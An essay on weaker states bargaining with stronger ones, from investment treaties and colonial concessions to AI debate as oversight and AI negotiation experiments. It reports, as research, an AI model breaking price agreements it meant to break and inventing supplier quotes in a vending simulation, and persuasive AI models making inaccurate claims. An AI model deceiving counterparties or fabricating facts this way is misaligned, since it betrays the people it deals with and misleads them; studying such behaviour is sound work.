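Poulsen found that many governments signed investment treaties without understanding them. In October 2001 Pakistan's Secretary of Law received a letter about a claim for more than $110 million by SGS, a Swiss inspection company. Pakistan had cancelled the company's contract five years earlier because it suspected bribery. The Secretary asked the Attorney General, Makhdoom Ali Khan, how SGS could use an investment treaty to do this. Khan was a leading expert on international law, but he had to look up the treaty and the arbitration centre on Google. The ministries had no files on the negotiations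 with Switzerland, and Khan found no sign that Parliament had ever discussed the treaty. Officials had treated such agreements as goodwill gestures to sign during state visits.

One country's missing files prove little about the others, so Poulsen combined archival research and more than a hundred interviews with a statistical analysis of when countries signed. Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, conclude that developing countries often ignored the risks until an investor brought a claim against them. The statistical results in Poulsen's thesis point the same way:

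- Countries signed far fewer treaties after their first claim, and the drop coincided with the claim.
- They reacted less to claims against other countries in their region than to claims against themselves.
- The drop was larger for treaties with real economic importance than for those signed mainly as a photo opportunity.

These results are hard to explain if governments had understood the risks and accepted them in order to compete. A government that was weighing the risks should have reacted to claims against its neighbours as well as claims against itself, since both show equally well how arbitrators can interpret a vague clause. Governments may have reacted differently to claims against themselves because such claims can cause a political scandal and show that their own officials are likely to break the rules. But neither reason explains why Pakistan had no records, or why officials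 in many countries told Poulsen that they had not realised the treaties were enforceable.

The evidence therefore suggests that governments accepted these terms so readily mainly because they misunderstood them. Competition probably still mattered, since governments tended to sign after their rivals for investment had done so. Misunderstanding can also make competition more effective, because a government that sees no drawbacks to a treaty needs little pressure to sign it. Poulsen found some governments that had carefully weighed the benefits and drawbacks, but they were rare.

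Outside advice did not correct the mistake. In *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015), Poulsen describes how World Bank officials, UN officials and Western lawyers promoted the treaties. But the promised benefits were sometimes real. Bauerle Danzman (2016) found that treaties with strong arbitration terms were associated with more investment in infrastructure, while treaties without them were not. Some signatories may have got the investment they wanted, even if they did not know what they had given up for it.

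States learned from experience slowly and incompletely. *Last Year's Model?* finds that after facing arbitration, states changed the rules on how they must treat investors, but it finds no such effect on the rules for settling disputes.

Pakistan and Switzerland had the same text, but Pakistan's officials did not work out what a tribunal could do with its broad wording years later. A counterpart that reasons much better could exploit the same weakness without concealing anything. A state facing such a counterpart could also have less chance to learn, if the first serious claim caused an irreversible loss.

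### Two rulers who found the difference

In other cases the document differed from what the weaker side had agreed to. In October 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, put his mark on a concession to agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, led by Charles Rudd. It gave them exclusive rights to all the minerals in his kingdom and "full power to do all things that they may deem necessary" to extract them. In return the agents promised £100 a month, 1,000 rifles with ammunition, and a gunboat on the Zambezi.

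The missionary Charles Helm, who interpreted, later wrote that Rudd's party had also made spoken promises that were not in the document. They would bring no more than ten white men to work in the country, would not dig near towns, and would obey the king's laws.

Lobengula discovered the problem within months, when rival concession hunters who wanted the minerals for their own backers spread the word that he had sold his country. He announced in a newspaper that he was suspending the concession, sent envoys to London, and told Queen Victoria in April 1889 that he would not recognise the document. Britain nevertheless gave Rhodes's company a royal charter that October, partly on the basis of the concession. Settlers arrived under the company's protection in 1890, and the company conquered the kingdom three years later.

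In May 1889 Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Amharic version of Article 17 allowed him to conduct his dealings with other powers through the Italian government, while in the Italian version he consented to do so. Italy then told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik found out in 1890, when European governments answered his letters by referring him to Rome. He protested, renounced the treaty in 1893, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence.

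Once a state has signed, discovering a trick helps only as far as the state has alternatives to the deal. Both rulers discovered that the written terms differed from what they had been told, and Lobengula did so sooner. But Menelik had a written version in his own language that the treaty itself made official, while Lobengula had only spoken promises and an interpreter's memory of them. More importantly, Menelik had a large army with modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and France and Russia were willing to deal with him.

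Comparing versions also works only when the deception is in the wording. If both sides read the same words but only one can foresee their effects, as with the investment treaties, the weaker side needs advice from someone else who can.

### Borrowing a rival's judgment

Lobengula learned about the concession from people with an interest in exposing it. AI researchers have tested a more organised version of this idea, called debate, in which two capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. They developed debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but a weaker state judging a complicated offer has much the same problem.

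Relying on one adviser instead can go badly wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the good adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Governments rarely get quick feedback on treaties, and when people in the study got no feedback, the bad adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%.

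Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate worked well when the judges lacked facts. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. The judges' accuracy fell when a single adviser was made more persuasive, but rose when both debaters were, because the debater with the true answer benefited more.

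Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave judges and debaters the same information on mathematics, coding and logic questions. Weaker AI judges did little or no better with a debate than when they answered alone. A single adviser that chose its own answer was as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

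In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges assess claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were people without expertise or weaker AI models, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the judges' accuracy without help and then with it. Guessing would give 50%.

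| Judges | What they lacked | With one adviser | With two debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | The text | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | The text | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Expertise | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Some ability | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Carro and colleagues) | Much ability | Not tested | 72% → 47.5% |

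People without expertise improved, but 58% is still close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's fall after a debate could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a very small model, was too large for that. Gemma would have done much better if it had ignored the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%.

Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident each person was, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. A ministry could therefore collect its reviewers' opinions separately before they meet.

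Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify two conditions that may explain the mixed results. They had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In all three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of simply accepting them. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition makes sense, because a judge who cannot check any of the arguments can only choose the debater who sounds better.

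Almost all of the gain from debate came from the critic's first statement, so a state could get much of the benefit by asking a rival expert for one list of specific objections. A very weak judge may also need to hear the reply to those objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge, which gained more than a normal judge from hearing the first debater's answer.

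A judge's chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight by a chain of AI systems, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. They rated general ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap between the first supervisor and the final system, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often against still stronger systems. In their experiments, success depended mostly on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. A weaker state may therefore gain more by training its own reviewers than by hiring a more capable adviser.

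Very weak judges may do better if the experts settle their differences first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and give the judge a reconciled answer to check. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered stronger judges' accuracy.

But an agreed answer is only useful if the experts have no shared reason to mislead the judge. In 1889 Rhodes merged his interests with those of his main competitors for the Ndebele minerals, so they no longer had a reason to warn Lobengula about him. A weaker state that rents both of its AI debaters from companies in the leading country could lose its independent advice in the same way.

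## Bargaining against a more capable negotiator

A weaker state can know what an offer is worth and still get a bad price because the other side bargains better. Suppose the navy that wants the island's harbour cannot threaten anyone, but has far more skilled negotiators. Any rent between $4 million and $10 million a year suits both sides, so $7 million would split the gains evenly. Perfect negotiators might get the rent down to just over $4 million. The island would then receive almost $3 million a year less than under an even split, but would still be no worse off than if it had refused.

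A more capable negotiator can therefore take only the weaker side's share of the gains through skill alone, as long as the weaker side knows its outside option and understands the terms. The negotiator can take more by convincing the island that its fishing income is about to fall to $1 million, which makes a rent of $2 million look attractive.

It is hard to measure how much of the bargaining range a better negotiator takes in diplomacy, because nobody can rerun a treaty negotiation with a different ambassador. With AI agents, researchers can rerun the same negotiation and change only the negotiator.

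### Project Deal

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees in San Francisco $100 each to spend in a market for their own belongings, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then bargained with one another on the employees' behalf. No one could intervene, and deals did not need human approval.

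Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would count. After surveying them, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

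In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Using the weaker agent therefore cost people roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

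These price estimates cover only completed deals. Opus agents may have found more eager buyers instead of bargaining harder with the same ones, in which case the estimates overstate their bargaining skill.

People's instructions to their agents mattered much less than which model the agents used. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

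The agents in Project Swap traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A government with an excellent AI negotiator would still have to work out what the country wants and tell the agent.

### Losses that nobody notices

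Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 sees a reasonable price and has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This is only weak evidence that people could not tell the difference, because at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. People may also care more about getting the snowboard they wanted than about saving a few dollars.

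If governments have the same blind spot, they may never correct the problem, because a government that does not know it is getting poor terms has no reason to hire better negotiators or walk away. The governments that signed investment treaties learned of the risks when an investor filed a claim, but a similar event might never reveal a poor price. A government can compare its terms with those the same counterpart gave other countries, unless the counterpart insists on secrecy. It can also rehearse the negotiation with several different AI agents and see how much the results vary.

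The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which built the agents, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Higher stakes could make the stronger agents more aggressive, but could also make people check prices more carefully.

An earlier benchmark, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), also found that weaker agents got worse prices when haggling over real cars, electronics and houses. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, played both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the list price. GPT-3.5, a much older model, got only 3% off when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and gave 17% off when selling to it. Some weaker buyers paid more than the list price after telling the seller how much they could spend.

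### Upgrading one side at a time

A larger experiment shows how a stronger agent gets its advantage. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI agents bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60 and knows more than the seller about how many it can sell. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay makes the deal worth less to both, and they get nothing if they fail to agree.

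The table shows the buyer's share of the gains when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its smaller relative GPT-5-mini took each role:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

In either role, GPT-5.2 took a larger share than GPT-5-mini would have. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 earned $931 as the seller and GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 did this by holding out 0.43 rounds longer on average. These mixed pairs always reached agreement and achieved about 97% of the possible joint gains, about the same as pairs of identical models, so almost everything GPT-5-mini lost went to GPT-5.2.

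How much a better model helped depended on whether it was buying or selling. Against GPT-5.2, a seller that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 would keep 14 percentage points more of the gains, but a buyer that did the same would keep only about 3 points more. A weaker state should therefore test whether a better negotiator would help in its position before paying a lot for one.

Patience affected the split of the gains more than ability did. Across pairs of different models and pairs of identical ones, the buyer got about 67% of the gains when delay hurt the seller much more, and about 26% when it hurt the buyer much more. This gap of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point gap between GPT-5.2 buying from GPT-5-mini and the reverse. A state that can wait, as Canada could in 2026, may therefore make up for much of its disadvantage in skill. It can also instruct an AI agent to bargain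 as if the state had more time than it does. But the agents in the experiment took each other's stated patience as fact, whereas a well-informed counterpart may know the state's real deadline.

The models also left the side in the weaker position with more than theory predicts. In pairs of identical models, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40% of the gains, while perfectly calculating negotiators would have left it about 13%. All nine models in the study moved towards even splits in this way. If more capable agents come closer to the theoretical result, the side in a weak bargaining position will get a smaller share against them than it does against current models.

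General ability was a poor guide to which model would win when the models came from different companies. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the gains when it bought from the top models of OpenAI and Alibaba. It opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gains, which worked well against models that made softer counteroffers. A model can be good at finding valuable deals and still give most of the value away. Pairs of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max agents had achieved almost 99% of the possible joint gains, slightly more than pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to the Google and OpenAI models.

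Weak agents sometimes accepted contracts that were worse than no deal. This happened in 19% of negotiations between the least capable models and never between the most capable ones. An automatic check of expected profit would catch these mistakes. For the island, it would reject a rent of $3.9 million but allow one of $4.1 million.

### Whether models use what they know

A more capable negotiator may know the other side's limits and priorities, but that helps only if it can use the knowledge to get better terms. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested four small OpenAI models on a house sale in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000. When either the buyer or the seller had better alternatives and more time, GPT-4.1-nano, given details about the house, typically settled at $235,000 whichever side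 had the advantage. Newer models do seem to use at least one kind of leverage, since patience strongly affected the split in Liang and Xu's experiment.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities in a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. The model, Qwen3-235B, interpreted the list and referred to it correctly in its reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the seller's score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069 compared with when neither had one, on a scale from 0 (walking away) to 1 (an ideal deal). Sellers mostly used the list to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. Making agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

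Some late-2026 models bargain harder when they know more about what the other side wants. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. In a bartering game, the agents learned either which good the other side preferred or exactly how much it valued each one. When given exact values, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the two sides' combined gain. For GPT-6 Sol pairs, the combined gain fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum.

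In another game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single price, with an even split scoring 1 and no deal scoring 0. Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 when both agents knew each other's limits exactly instead of knowing only that a deal was possible. A deal that scores 0.17 gives one side about 96% of the gains, although failed talks also lowered the average. Claude Opus 5.5 still divided the gains evenly. These tests give a state good reason to keep secret the lowest offer it would accept, even from an AI adviser that the other side might be able to read, although they do not show what a stronger model would take from a weaker one.

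### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

The ability to walk away limits how hard a stronger negotiator can push. Researchers from MIT and Johns Hopkins invited people from more than 40 countries to design negotiating agents, then ran over 180,000 negotiations between them. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that one agent, instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, did badly because other agents kept walking away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an earlier paper on the competition, found that longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. GPT-5.2 gained by holding out in the supply-contract experiment, but the other side in that experiment would have got nothing by leaving.

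Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible. It won good terms for itself and left the other side satisfied. A very capable negotiator would probably behave more like this than like a bully, so a state should not take a pleasant negotiation as evidence of a fair deal.

The company that makes the stronger agent could limit how far it presses its advantage. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But a weaker state cannot rely on such limits if the leading state trains its own negotiating agents.

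### People against AI negotiators

By early 2026 AI agents could negotiate as well as people with negotiation training. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at the end of a negotiation course negotiated with GPT-5, selling a property in 89 sessions and negotiating a job offer in 55 others. GPT-5 matched or outperformed them. The students had been taught this type of negotiation immediately before the job-offer sessions, so training diplomats, the usual advice to small states, may not be enough. GPT-5 is also a generation behind the GPT-6 models that Erdogan and colleagues tested.

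Organising the negotiating process better helped weaker AI models a lot and the best ones only a little. PieArena gave each model one tool to track what the other side seemed to want and another to plan each round. With these tools, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh of 13 models in negotiations over several issues. A state without access to the best AI system could narrow the gap in the same way.

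A capable counterpart can also increase the joint gains. On a similar job-offer task, pairs of students achieved 87% of the possible joint gains on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, about 10% more. But a party whose share falls from 50% to 35% needs the joint gains to grow by 43% to break even.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises bargaining games in which groups of people and groups of AI agents gained about the same overall. The AI agents made modest proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

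People have also beaten AI agents by fooling them. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A weaker state might find a similar flaw in a stronger side's negotiator, but it could not count on the flaw lasting until the next round of talks.

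### Wider gaps and repeated deals

The gaps in ability in these experiments were small compared with the one a state might face. The widest was in the 2025 consumer benchmark, where Qwen models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters negotiated with one another. Larger models got better prices as buyers and as sellers. No experiment has tested a gap so wide that one side cannot follow the other's reasoning at all.

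The stakes were also small, and the sale of a $12 item doesn't get the months of study that a government would give a treaty. More preparation might help the weaker side, but a treaty also has far more clauses for a better reasoner to exploit. In addition, every party could walk away without punishment. If the stronger side can punish a refusal with tariffs, the weaker side has reason to accept worse terms, and the stronger side can use its skill to push the deal towards that lower limit.

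Most of the experiments also consisted of single bargains. One exception is a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, in which three AI models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, including some it had proposed intending to break. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus also invented cheaper quotes to get discounts from suppliers. Its average final balance of $11,182 was a record for the benchmark. Its rivals complained to a simulated manager, who never intervened.

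Even honest deals can weaken one side if it keeps getting the smaller share. Suppose two countries start with wealth of 100 each, and their deals increase their combined wealth by 10% a year. If the weaker negotiator gets 35% of each year's gain, after twenty years it has about 500 and the other country has about 845. Every deal left the weaker negotiator better off than no deal would have, but the other country is now 1.7 times as rich and can more easily punish a refusal.

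## Who in the weaker state says yes

A weak state's fate depends partly on whose consent counts, because the stronger side has to satisfy only those people. A parliament can reject a treaty that a president has signed, and a king can profit from a treaty that ruins his kingdom. Models of bargaining usually leave out these conflicts because they treat a state as one person with one set of interests.

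### How a strict parliament can improve the terms

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. A leader bargains both with a foreign government and with whoever has to ratify the result at home, which may be a legislature, an army, a group of unions or public opinion. Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal has to lie in the win-sets of both sides.

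In the earlier example of the island and the navy, the bargaining range for the rent was $4 million to $10 million a year, with an even split at $7 million. If the island's parliament will ratify nothing below $6 million, the range starts at $6 million and the even split rises to $8 million. The island gains $1 million a year without negotiating more skillfully. If parliament insists on $11 million, there is no deal, and the island is left with its outside option.

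Thomas Schelling had argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is hard to pressure. Strong states use this too. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. In a small, open economy more people would suffer from a breakdown, so its government is easier to pressure. Dictators are also at a disadvantage, because few counterparts will believe a dictator who claims that opposition at home rules out a concession.

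Governments often misjudge each other's domestic politics. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, negotiators were usually wrong about what their counterparts could get approved at home. Such ignorance lets a government bluff about what it can get approved, but a much better-informed counterpart would not be fooled. A real legal requirement, such as a two-thirds vote, would be as effective in bargaining as before, because it does not depend on the other side's ignorance.

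The stronger side can also find allies inside the weaker state, as the United States did among Hawaii's sugar planters. Ratification depends less on the total benefit to the country than on who receives it. If the island's parliament is one vote short of approving a rent of $5 million, the navy could raise the rent by $1 million a year or pay once for a $200,000 road in a wavering member's district.

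Foreign offers can also break a domestic deadlock for good reasons. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In Putnam's account, each policy already had supporters at home who could not get it adopted on their own.

### How to buy a leader cheaply

A strict ratifier protects a country only if the ratifier bears the country's losses. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models deals in which a donor pays a government for a policy the donor wants, such as a military base. In the model, each leader wants to stay in office and needs the support of a "winning coalition", drawn from a larger pool of people who have some say in choosing the leader.

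Suppose the concession costs each of a country's million citizens $100, or $100 million in all. A ruler who relies on 1,000 officers and officials needs only $100,000 to cover their losses. If the donor pays $5 million, the ruler can give each of these backers $1,000 and keep $4 million. The ruler and the backers, the only people whose consent matters, are then better off, but the country as a whole has lost $95 million.

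A leader who relies on 400,000 backers would need $40 million just to compensate them. A donor who values the concession at $10 million will therefore buy it only from the first leader, while a donor who values it at $60 million could buy it from either. That $40 million is still far less than the $100 million the concession costs the country, so majority support does not prove that a deal is good for the country.

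In the model, leaders with large coalitions reward their supporters mostly through public goods, such as roads and courts, because cash spread over so many people is worth little to each. That makes it harder to compensate supporters for an unpopular concession. Compensating them is easier when the leader can recruit replacements from a large pool, because each supporter then has reason to settle for less.

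The model predicts that small-coalition governments are more likely to receive aid, but that among recipients, those with larger coalitions get more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found support for this in American aid data from the decades after the Second World War, and their 2009 paper, *A Political Economy of Aid*, found further support in the aid that rich countries gave between 1960 and 2001. This pattern fits the idea that donors are buying something, since a donor who just liked dictators would have no reason to give them less.

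They conclude that such aid helps the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens. The evidence is better for the benefit to leaders than for the harm to citizens. Aid records show who received money, but not how much each concession harmed the public, so the conclusion about harm comes from the model's assumptions. Some aid also goes to countries because they are poor, whoever governs them.

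### What the East India Company offered Indian rulers

Through subsidiary alliances, the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India, offered rulers protection instead of cash. The Company stationed troops in a ruler's territory and promised to defend him. In return, he paid for the troops and gave up control of his dealings with other powers.

Nizam Ali Khan of Hyderabad had reason to want such protection. The neighbouring Marathas had defeated him in 1795 while the Company stood aside. In 1798 he agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for six battalions of Company troops and to disband his own best force, some 14,000 men under French officers. Two years later he handed over the lands he had gained from wars against Mysore, so that their revenue would pay for the troops permanently. In return, the Company declared that it had no concern with his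 relatives, subjects or servants, and that his authority over them was absolute. His dynasty kept the throne until India took over the state in 1948.

In Awadh, a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain, the ruler had less choice. The Company had put Saadat Ali Khan on the throne in 1798, and he resisted its demands for almost two years, at one point proposing to abdicate. In 1801 he gave up about half his territory to pay for Company troops and agreed to disband most of his own army. The Company guaranteed him and his heirs the rest of the territory. He also promised to govern so that his subjects prospered, and to take the Company's advice on how. In 1856 the Company cited misgovernment to annex what was left. Wajid Ali Shah, the last king, refused to sign a treaty giving up his powers, but Awadh no longer had an army that could stop the annexation.

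Both states lost most of their ability to refuse later demands, while the rulers who signed kept their thrones and gained protection from rivals at home. Thomas Munro, a senior Company officer, criticised the system in 1817, arguing that British troops prevented the palace coups, rebellions and foreign conquests that usually removed bad Indian rulers.

Unlike a single cash payment, protection makes the next concession cheaper to buy, because a ruler backed by foreign troops needs fewer supporters at home. A country with a large lead in AI could offer similar protection through surveillance and security systems that let a ruler manage with fewer loyal soldiers and officials.

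There is some statistical evidence that outside income has a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that governments with income from aid or natural resources tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian. But Bermeo, who drew partly on their data, found that the link between aid and a lower chance of democratic change held only during the Cold War. Donors may have cared less about keeping particular rulers in power after it ended.

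The rulers' private interests explain only part of what happened in India. Tipu Sultan of Mysore fought the East India Company and died when it stormed his capital in 1799. Hyderabad might have done no better by refusing its treaty, even if its whole population had voted on it. The clearer loss was what the rulers gave up to stay in power, above all the armies their successors would have needed.

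### A veto from Moscow

In June 1947 the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, proposed an aid programme to rebuild Europe. Czechoslovakia's coalition government, led by the Communist Klement Gottwald, decided unanimously in early July to attend the planning conference in Paris. The decision needed no further approval at home.

On 9 July Gottwald, Foreign Minister Jan Masaryk and Justice Minister Prokop Drtina met Stalin in Moscow. Stalin told them that the plan was meant to isolate the Soviet Union and that he would regard their attendance as an unfriendly act. The non-Communist ministers explained how much their country relied on Western trade, but he did not give way. The cabinet in Prague withdrew its acceptance the next day, again unanimously.

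In Putnam's terms, Moscow was a ratifier outside the country. A strict ratifier can improve the terms only if there is some version of the offer it would accept, but Stalin objected to Czechoslovakia taking part at all, so Washington could not have satisfied him with more money or looser conditions.

Rival powers can help a weak state, as France and Russia helped Menelik. But for Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union made an offer of American aid unusable. If the aid had brought the country a benefit of 10 and Soviet retaliation a loss of 15, refusing would have been the better choice. A government between two strong powers has to weigh one's offer against the other's reaction. Giving in to the other power may not protect the government from it, either. Czechoslovakia refused the aid, and its Communists still took full control of the country in February 1948.

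### Refusing an unfair offer

People may refuse a deal that would benefit them because they think the split is unfair. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept $1 out of $100, but in most societies people usually refuse offers below about a quarter of the total.

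Many researchers expected experienced negotiators to be more hard-headed. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) tested this with 102 American policy and business leaders, including former members of Congress and State Department officials, who had an average of 21 years of relevant experience. Each played the game once in each role with another member of the group, for a $100 lottery prize. Responders had to state the lowest offer they would accept. A group of 132 students played the same game among themselves.

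| | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leaders** | $43 | $31 |
| **Students** | $39 | $25 |

The leaders were more likely to refuse a low offer than either the students or a group of 1,007 online workers. They were also more patient and better at anticipating other players, which should have made them less demanding. Within both groups, patient and strategic players did accept lower offers, but leaders with longer careers asked for more. They may have learned that refusing low offers benefits them, or people who accept low offers may not rise to senior positions.

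A reputation for refusing can help a weak state, because a proposer who expects a refusal will offer more. The leaders' average offer was $12 above the average minimum, partly because nobody knew what a particular opponent would accept. A proposer who could predict each person's limit exactly would have had to pay only $31 on average. A much better-informed counterpart could therefore avoid paying the extra $12. Against such a counterpart, the weak state does better to commit publicly to a high minimum, for instance by law.

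The same habit hurts the weaker side when the other side loses little from a refusal. In the game, a player who refuses $20 loses $20 and costs the proposer $80. If a large state would lose only $5 from a small state's refusal, the threat to refuse would give the small state little leverage, and carrying it out would mostly hurt the small state. LeVeck and colleagues argue that nearly every country would gain even from an unequal climate agreement, and they think demands for fairness help explain the long deadlock in climate talks. Their players were equals bargaining over $100, so the study doesn't show how much unfairness a minister would accept from a superpower.

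Legislators also care about who they are bargaining with. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* tested 1,100 serving politicians in five countries with a similar game and found that they strongly favoured their own party. An opposition may therefore vote against a good treaty because the government negotiated it.

### Arguing for the offer in public

The side that makes an offer can also try to change what the recipient's public thinks of the offer. Governments have long used broadcasts and advertising for this, but AI systems can hold a separate conversation with every voter, which governments could not do.

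In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but almost 30% of those claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average.

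Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

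| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

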